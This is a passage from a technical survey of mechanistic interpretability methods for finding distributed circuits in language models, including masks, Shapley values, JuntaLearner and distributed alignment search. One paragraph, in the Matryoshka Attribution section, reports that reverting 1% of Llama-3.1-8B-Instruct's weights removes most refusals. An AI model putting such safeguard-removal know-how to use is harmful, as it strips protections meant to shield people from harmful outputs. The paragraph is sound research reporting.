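| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The chosen neurons had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question but little effect on other chains. The change is therefore concentrated in small, specific groups of neurons, but in 17 of the 28 chains whose answers flipped, no single neuron was necessary for the flip.

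Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B and calls the finding exploratory. Confidence also varied with the question and the model, so either of these might explain part of the difference.

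Simple arithmetic may explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 include two sets of five that don't overlap. If the lead is 4, it takes nine of the same neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. In the real groups, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets well ($R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90), and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted noticeably. Much of the non-uniqueness could therefore come from many small contributions and a small lead, without any separate mechanisms.

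A strong effect also doesn't prove that neurons carry the content of the answer. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing these neurons lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needs, not information about a particular capital.

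The same kind of control gave a different result for the two-step questions. Values from another chain lowered the lead by about 85% to 92% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% for values from the matching first step. This suggests that the neurons carry something specific to the question, but about half of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer, regardless of which values replace the originals. All these results are for groups of 12 neurons at the last token, in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

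Low confidence also differs from linguistic ambiguity, and the model's confidence here isn't very low, since a lead of 4 logits makes "Scar" about 55 times as likely as "Simba". An ambiguous prompt such as the one about the pizza could have a much smaller lead, and small sets of neurons might then flip the answer even if the model handled ambiguous and clear prompts in the same way. To test whether ambiguity makes a mechanism more distributed, a researcher would have to compare ambiguous and clear prompts with equal leads, or measure the change in logits instead of counting flips.

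## Which methods measure sets of components together?

A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ sets of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ sets. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years to test them all. Small sets are manageable, since there are only 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. But the IOI circuit has 26 heads, and there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ sets of that size.

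Researchers can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the sets. They can choose sets based on a hypothesis about the model, draw them at random, or use an optimiser to search for promising ones.

### How hard is the search?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an algorithm can find the right circuit without testing every set of components. They used multilayer perceptrons, treated single neurons as the components, and looked for a circuit below a given size that produces the full network's output by itself. They proved that this task is NP-hard even for a single input. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a large class of hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help, and no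 fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

These worst-case results mean that no fast algorithm works on every network, but one could still work on trained language models. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A fast algorithm can find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though the others may be superfluous. They suggest that ACDC is good at finding such circuits, which would explain why its results are sometimes useful but vary so much between tasks and settings.

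Backups are hard to rule out too. But if a researcher only checks whether the behaviour survives removals from one chosen group of neurons, the time required grows steeply with the size of the group, not the network, and a group of ten has only 1,024 subsets to test.

A search that removes one component at a time can stop before it finds the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a circuit combines three components by XOR. One carries $x_2$ and the other two both carry $x_1$, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the output is $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the output for some inputs, so the search stops. But removing both copies of $x_1$ at once leaves a correct circuit with one component. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.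 Language models can easily violate that condition, because some of their components have opposing effects, as name movers and negative name movers do.

When the condition holds, one can also look for the smallest circuit using what Hadad and colleagues call blocking sets. A set of components is a blocking set if every circuit must contain at least one of them. The smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest circuit. In the earlier example where any six of ten heads are enough, every group of five is a blocking set, and it takes six heads to include a member of each. However, the algorithm lists blocking sets in order of size, and in their experiments Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three, so they would have missed the blocking sets in this example. They also tested only small image classifiers. Proving that a circuit holds throughout a range of inputs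 or patched values took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit, while an ordinary search took less than a second.

### Knocking out groups

The simplest way to limit the search is to guess which components belong together, knock them out as a group, and retest the others to see which have become more important. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way.

A group knockout takes only one run per prompt, so it is feasible in large models. Minegishi and colleagues, for example, removed three heads together from Gemma-4-26B. A group knockout can reveal both redundancy and many small contributions, but only if the group is complete. Knocking out only four of the ten heads, for instance, would have no effect. Researchers with a good hypothesis can also test whether two mechanisms are independent by removing each separately and then both together.

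### Learned masks

With a learned mask, an optimiser chooses the group, as in the search for two IOI circuits with little overlap. Each component, or each edge between components, gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and its output during the run becomes

$$\alpha \times (\text{ordinary output}) + (1 - \alpha) \times (\text{corrupted output})$$

The model's answer now changes smoothly with every $\alpha$, so gradient descent can adjust them all at once. A penalty keeps the set small, and at the end the researcher rounds each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, applies this idea to edges. The optimiser always evaluates a whole set, so it can keep ten heads that have no effect separately, provided the threshold is soft enough to produce a usable gradient.

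An ordinary mask gives a circuit of one size, and the researcher has to train another for each further size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train for all sizes together. Each component $i$ has a score $s_i$. At every training step they draw a random number $k$ and set

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the $\alpha_i$ add up to $k$. They then adjust the scores to preserve the answer. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. A larger $k$ raises every mask but never changes their order, so the result is a single ranking. The top ten components are the circuit of size ten, and the circuit of size twenty contains them all, like nested Russian dolls.

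In tests on models up to the size of Llama-3.1-8B, this method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Training ordinary masks for many sizes took about 50 times as much compute and gave worse results. But the score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure based on accuracy, which gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, their standard method beats integrated gradients or comes close behind it, depending on the type of component.

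They also used the method to look for a concentrated change in a model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Llama-3.1-8B after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of its parameters to their values before that training raised its score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Undoing a small part of the change is enough to remove most refusals, though other small parts might work equally well.

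### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A mask that preserves the answer with as few components as possible can leave out one member of an OR pair, because either member is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse this problem using AND gates, OR gates and what they call ADDER gates, which sum their inputs.

One proof shows that the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour includes all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate. Two researchers can therefore find different but correct circuits in the same model if one asks what is enough to keep a behaviour and the other asks what must be removed to stop it.

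Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search and comparing the edges they return:

| Noising search | Denoising search | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the edge | Misses it | AND |
| Misses the edge | Finds it | OR |
| Finds the edge | Finds it | ADDER |

This takes only twice the computation of an ordinary search. They tested which search methods recover which gates on a one-layer transformer built to contain all three types. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the task requires.

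The labels depend on the two searches being equally strict. If the denoising search has a higher threshold, it may miss an edge into an ADDER gate, which then looks like part of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how well the two searches are aligned. A perfect backup is a harder case, because it has no effect in either direction when tested alone. Chen and colleagues also say that these three kinds of gates can represent any circuit. That is true in logic, but "any six of ten" would require 210 AND gates, one for each group of six, and the model has no components that correspond to those gates.

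### Searching for the largest joint effect

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, look for the set whose corruption changes the output most. Write $m_i = 1$ if component $i$ gets its corrupted value and $m_i = 0$ if it doesn't. With $N$ components and a limit of $S$ on the size of the set, the problem is

$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \ell(m) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i m_i \le S$$

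where $\ell(m)$ is the size of the effect. Their algorithm allows each $m_i$ to take any value between 0 and 1, then minimises

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

The fraction shrinks as the effect grows, which keeps the optimiser stable even if the effect is unbounded. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises large sets. The $\lambda_2$ term is largest when every $m_i$ is 0.5 and zero when each is 0 or 1, so it discourages half-selected components. Both penalties start small and increase during training, and the algorithm stops once at most $S$ components have values above 0.5.

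One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she". Replacing the model's activations on this prompt with those from the version ending in "he" changes how strongly the model favours the stereotypical continuation. The table gives the effects of sets of attention heads in GPT-2 medium.

| Method | Effect of 10% of heads | Effect of 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
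| Heads with the largest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Adding the best next head each time | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The gradient search did nearly as well as adding heads one by one and was 229 times faster. But ranking heads individually was not much worse, and in one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B it did better (0.450 against 0.366 for 10% of heads). The largest model tested was LLaMA-13B, on a task about variables in equations. With a limit of ten components, the search selected eight heads and two MLP blocks.

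Yan and colleagues also found pairs of heads whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Some of this difference may come from the measure, which is the relative change in a ratio of probabilities. If two heads each raise the ratio by 10%, together they raise it by 21%, even if neither influences the other. On a logarithmic scale, such as the logit difference, their contributions would add.

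### Averaging over sets

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. Suppose we switch on a model's heads one at a time in a random order and record how much performance improves when head $h$ joins. Its Shapley value is the average improvement over all possible orders $Q$:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left[ V(A_q \cup \{h\}) - V(A_q) \right]$$

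Here $A_q$ is the set of heads that come before $h$ in order $q$, and $V$ is the model's performance with only the given heads switched on.

The Shapley value finds the ten heads that every single-head test missed. A head changes the result only when it is the sixth to join, which happens in a tenth of all orders, so each head gets 0.1 and the scores add up to 1. However, the Shapley value doesn't show how heads work together. Each head in a pair gets 0.5 whether the pair is AND, OR or additive.

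The exact calculation needs $2^N$ evaluations for $N$ heads, so Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, sample random orders in which to remove the heads. They stop sampling a head once they are confident that its value is positive or negative. Following *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022), they also ignore sets with fewer than half the heads. Ignoring these sets saves time but can hide redundancy. For example, if a model had ten heads and any four were enough for a behaviour, the behaviour would fail only when fewer than four remained. The method ignores sets that small, so it would give every head a score of zero.

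Fekete and Bjerva adapted BERT and RoBERTa, which each have 144 heads and no more than 125 million parameters, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Removing the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction, about 7% of the total, substantially lowered accuracy, and related constructions often relied on similar heads. This suggests that much of the processing is fairly concentrated, although accuracy fell almost steadily as they removed more heads, with no clear cutoff between important and unimportant ones.

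Sampling is unnecessary when there are few enough players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides credit between a single head's queries, keys and values, which requires only eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates terms for pairs and triples of heads in models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, but it bases them on how varied and how correlated the heads' attention patterns are, not on interventions. Its scores therefore measure shared information, which is not evidence that the heads jointly affect the output. It also approximates Shapley values using only single heads and pairs, an approximation that would give all ten heads in the example zero even if it used causal effects instead of these measures.

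### Slaying the Hydra

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues address self-repair directly. When they corrupt a set of components $M$, they can hold some later components $W$ at their clean values so that these can't compensate. They call the held components witnesses. The noising effect becomes

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

If a main head has a perfect backup, noising the main head alone has an effect of 0. If we also hold the backup at its clean output, where it contributes nothing, the behaviour fails and we measure the main head's full effect of 1. In the story of Suzy and Billy, this is like stipulating that Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle even if Suzy doesn't throw.

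In the IOI circuit, this reverses the order of the two groups:

| Heads | Ordinary noising score | Score with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Holding components fixed can also block routes that the model really uses. The induction heads in this circuit work through the S-inhibition heads, so holding the latter at their clean values would hide much of what the induction heads do. If we held every later head, little would remain beyond each head's direct effect on the output. Researchers rarely know in advance which components are backups and which are part of the normal route, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over randomly chosen sets $M$ and $W$:

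$$\text{WISE} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\left[ Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)) \right]$$

WISE stands for witness-integrated set effect. To score a single head, they compare the average for sets that contain it with the average for sets of the same size that don't. The sizes have to match because larger sets tend to do more damage whatever they contain. This takes many runs for each head, so for large models they use a gradient method called JuntaLearner instead:

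1. Give every head the same adjustable number.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and select the $k$ heads with the highest results. Draw several sets this way.
3. Corrupt each set in clean runs, with or without witnesses, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
5. When the top heads stop changing, or after a fixed number of steps, reduce $k$ and continue. For Llama-3.1-8B, $k$ fell from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7.
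6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded throughout training.

The large early sets are likely to include both a main head and its backups, so their joint effect is visible even without witnesses. The smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested five tasks on each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each ranking on faithfulness, removal (how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is corrupted) and specificity (removal minus the damage to other tasks). The scores have a maximum of 1 and give more weight to small circuits.

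| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head noising, by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head noising, by size of effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than ordinary single-head noising. Keeping the sign of each head's effect, so that heads that work against the answer don't rank highly, improves results much more than testing heads in sets. The scores in the top row are also somewhat inflated, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used those same scores to choose the settings.

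The evidence for the individual parts of the method is weak too. Starting with large sets improved the estimated scores on every model compared with training on single heads, but always by less than one standard deviation. The standard settings use no witnesses, and using all eligible later heads as witnesses, by holding them fixed, slightly lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but reduced removal and faithfulness. Although witnesses correct the ranking of the name movers, they don't generally produce better circuits.

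JuntaLearner's advantage was clearest on Llama-3.1-8B, where it did better on average than the other methods on all three measures across the five tasks. Its training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching all 1,024 heads separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than single-head patching.

In the box task, one of the five tasks, the corrupted prompt asks about the same box but changes the object inside. Heads that carry the box's position have the same information in both prompts, so corrupting them would have little effect. The test can find the heads that retrieve the object, but it is poorly suited to finding the heads that locate it, and the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms differ in how they locate it.

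The results for JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution reflect what each method optimises. Matryoshka Attribution corrupts everything outside the circuit to learn which components are enough to keep the behaviour, whereas JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit to learn which components must be removed to stop it. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution was more faithful in eight, while JuntaLearner was better on removal in 12 and on specificity in 13. On MIB's public test data, Matryoshka Attribution's faithfulness rose earlier as the circuits grew, but JuntaLearner's circuits stayed much closer to the model's performance. Summed over 12 tests, their closeness scores were 9.1 and 1.0 in JuntaLearner's favour.

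### What a ranking leaves out

These methods deal mainly with small contributions and redundancy:

| Method | Many small contributions | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Group knockouts | Yes, if the group contains enough of them | Yes, if the group contains all the alternatives |
| Masks that preserve the answer | Yes | May keep one alternative and drop the others |
| Gates | Only those above the search's threshold | OR gates, but not perfect backups |
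| Multi-component tracing | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes, with enough sampling |
| JuntaLearner | Yes | Yes |

None of these methods separates several mechanisms that are active on the same prompt. They also average over prompts, so they can blend mechanisms that alternate between prompts unless the researcher groups the prompts first. Most of them patch whole heads, neurons or edges, so they also have trouble with a value stored along a direction. Arora and colleagues also trained masks over sparse autoencoder features, which are directions, but those directions have to be found first.

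Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner both return a ranking, and a ranking yields only one nested family of circuits. Suppose head A restores 60% of a behaviour by itself, while B and C restore all of it together but nothing separately. The best circuit with one head is A and the best with two is B and C, but no ranking can give both. This may be uncommon in practice, since Arora and colleagues found that ordinary masks trained for different sizes were nearly nested. But even when the best circuits are nested, a ranking doesn't show whether a completely different circuit would have worked just as well.

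A score averaged over many sets also doesn't show which components depend on which. Researchers have to test specific combinations to find that out. This is feasible for a short list, as Yavuz showed by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but the 72 heads in the box circuit have about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ subsets, which is too many to test. A ranking could supply a shorter list, although the combinations would then leave out any backup the ranking missed.

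## Are there better units than heads and neurons?

Heads and neurons are parts of a transformer's design, but training needn't give each one a separate function. A mechanism may therefore look distributed only because researchers describe it in the wrong units.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons are

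$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and a researcher copies $h_1$ from a run in which both are 1. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". It would have changed to "true" if $h_1$ held only the first input, but each neuron holds a mixture of the two. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the coordinates along the new axes are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying the $x_1$ coordinate instead of $h_1$ brings the sum to 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

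### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation of a real network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, with named intermediate variables. For the box task, one variable could be the position in the list of the box in the question.
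2. They choose a layer and a token position, and decide how many dimensions each variable gets.
3. They run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, and rotate both hidden vectors with the same matrix $R$.
4. They overwrite the variable's coordinates in the base vector with those from the source vector, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
5. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but never the network's own weights, to make the answers agree.

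If $P$ selects the variable's coordinates, the new hidden vector is

$$h' = R^{-1}\left[(I-P)R\,h_{\text{base}} + P R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

This is activation patching in a learned set of axes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as containing activity that doesn't matter to the behaviour.

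Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. A natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that was 100% accurate on the training pairs. The best alignment to groups of whole neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have rejected the algorithm.

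A subspace with a perfect score may still not contain what it seems to. In the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". When the researchers applied a second rotation to this subspace, they could identify the words from it with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace apparently held the words' identities rather than the result of comparing them. A second rotation did not separate out the inputs' identities in the other network's equality subspaces.

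DAS also requires the researcher to guess how many dimensions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes this step. It learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, along with the rotation itself. The mask determines how much of the source value replaces the base value. The researcher still has to supply the algorithm and choose where in the model to look.

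### Causal abstraction

The theory behind DAS is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, in which a great many small variables interact. The theory specifies when a few large variables can stand in for them. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm, $x$ an input and $I$ an intervention, and let $\tau$ translate from the network's terms into the algorithm's. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if, for every input and every intervention the translation covers,

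$$\tau(L_I(x)) = H_{\tau(I)}(\tau(x))$$

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. The strict version of the theory also requires each variable in $H$ to have its own non-overlapping group of neurons. DAS relaxes this second requirement by allowing the neuron activations to be rotated before they are divided into groups.

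When a variable occupies several dimensions, a group of coordinates represents it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved which coordinate changes always preserve the match between groups and variables. One can change the coordinates within a group in any reversible way and then reorder them, provided one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which group. Any other change breaks the match for at least one algorithm.

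For example, suppose two binary coordinates represent the variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a researcher replaces the first coordinate with $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the variables is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first, rather than setting the first to a fixed value. A whole subspace can therefore have a definite causal meaning even when its individual axes have none. There can still be more than one way to align a network with an algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues found even in their XOR network.

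### A part that does more than the whole

A learned subspace may change the answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output by way of three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

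Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 5. Patching either of the first two neurons alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which combines them, gives $h = (4, 1, 3)$ and an output of 5. The change in the disconnected neuron has activated the dormant one, and the output is the same as if the patch had replaced the real signal in the third neuron. An optimiser that searches for directions with the right effect on the output could find this one as easily as the third neuron.

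Makelov and colleagues then found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP, which lies between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute little to this signal. They used DAS to find a direction for the signal in this MLP, then patched along it between sentences that introduced the two names in opposite orders. A successful patch should reduce the correct name's lead over the other.

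- Patching the whole MLP block increased the lead by 8%.
- Patching the learned direction alone reduced it by 46.7%.
- Patching only the part of that direction that the block's output weights can read reduced it by 13.5%.
- Patching only the part that they ignore had no effect.

Most of the learned direction's effect therefore comes from the combination of the two parts. Many such combinations are possible because this block has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on its output. The researchers connect the same problem to fact editing, where a small change to an MLP block's weights can make a model state a new fact even if that block never stored the old one.

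Makelov and colleagues still see some use for subspace patching. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed their checks, and they consider it a faithful representation of the name's position. They concede that their toy example depends on the choice of axes, because in a rotated version of the hidden layer the misleading direction would be the one that carries the signal. In a real model, that rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The GPT-2 result could also mean that two signals in the MLP block normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP block in such a position contains a cancelling pair.

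Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Zhengxuan Wu and others dispute that the pathway is dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask instead why a learned part of a vector so often has a larger effect than the whole vector. Even the position direction that Makelov and colleagues trust reduced the lead by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the entire residual stream at that point.

Copying part of a change can affect the output more than copying all of it. Suppose switching prompts changes a vector by $(3, 4)$, and the output depends only on the first coordinate. Copying the whole vector changes the output by 3. This change splits into a part along the direction $(2, 1)$, which is $(4, 2)$, and a perpendicular remainder, which is $(-1, 2)$. Copying the first part alone changes the output by 4, and copying the remainder alone changes it by −1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects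 of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for the network to be roughly linear. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction.

The usual training loss for DAS rewards larger effects, so training favors directions like this. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the last residual vector before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Some direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS found one in 1,096 of them. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the prompt, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but trained to match the effect of copying the whole vector, the resulting effect was typically within 3% of it.

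DAS also had a larger effect than whole-vector patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six small models. In one example, a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector at the review's verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the prompt, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. Across all the places, holding later attention weights fixed removed 58% of the excess, so much of it comes from learned directions that make later heads attend more to the patched word.

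A high DAS score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a variable at the patched location, unless copying the whole vector there also has a substantial effect. Even that comparison could miss information that matters only when several places change at once, like the ten heads that need a total of six, because Tanyel and Ayvaz checked each place only alone and together with one other part of the sentence.

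### Can any algorithm fit any network?

A rotation is a fairly restrictive map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can align practically any network with any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
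- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so it loses no information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation can produce any given output.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that a hidden vector identifies the input completely. An unrestricted map can therefore compute any variable in the algorithm from that vector, store its value in chosen coordinates, and, after a swap, output a hidden vector that happens to produce the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

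The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map, but Sutter and colleagues often found one. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tried to align Pythia models with a simple algorithm that does the IOI task by registering the order of the names and choosing accordingly. They got perfect alignment even in models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. Pythia-410m began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training, while a rotation came close to that accuracy only as the model learned.

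Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because some networks may store information in ways that a search limited to rotations would miss, but allowing any transformation lets researchers find whatever they look for. Using only rotations doesn't entirely prevent this. When Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks, it failed on small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search.

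Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They are even willing to say that the network implements every one of these algorithms, since each map gives the researcher real control over the network. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both don't. If the child does this by checking each pair for equality and comparing the results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An explanation should predict this kind of generalization, and a map built around particular inputs won't.

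They think this partly justifies linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction. They also know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, though small recurrent networks have learned such variables. Sutter and colleagues are less confident and cite several studies that find non-linear encoding.

Both sides agree that generalisation matters. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps had low accuracy when tested on names that didn't occur in training. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) reports a similar weakness in ordinary DAS, whose results fluctuated considerably on sentences with new vocabulary. Activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results and also found a concentrated mechanism in the usual units. In sentences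 such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the missing object of "liked", a few middle-layer heads in Pythia-1B carried most of the information to the verb. The same heads did so in seven different constructions. Words such as "any" and "ever", which need a context like negation, had no such shared mechanism.

But new examples don't expose every problem, since a direction that pushes every answer too far will do so on new names too. On unseen prompts about cities and other entities, DAS still exceeded the effect of replacing the whole prompt in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible.

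### One feature for many layers

Unlike DAS, sparse autoencoders don't need a hypothesis about which variables to look for. They learn a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers interpret these features afterwards. Barez and colleagues list known problems with this approach, including duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change with the random seed. Using features also doesn't guarantee a small circuit, as the garden-path sentences showed.

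An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder imitates an MLP block instead. It reads the block's input, activates a few features, and uses them to predict the block's output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ is the vector of features that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$ is

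$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^k$$

Suppose ten successive MLP blocks respond to the same fact, and each adds 0.1 to the logit of the answer. Patching the blocks separately would reveal ten weak effects. A cross-layer transcoder could represent them all with one feature that adds 0.1 in each layer. This description is more concentrated, and it may be a better account of what the model is doing. But the computation is still spread across ten blocks, so changing a single block would remove only a tenth of the combined effect.

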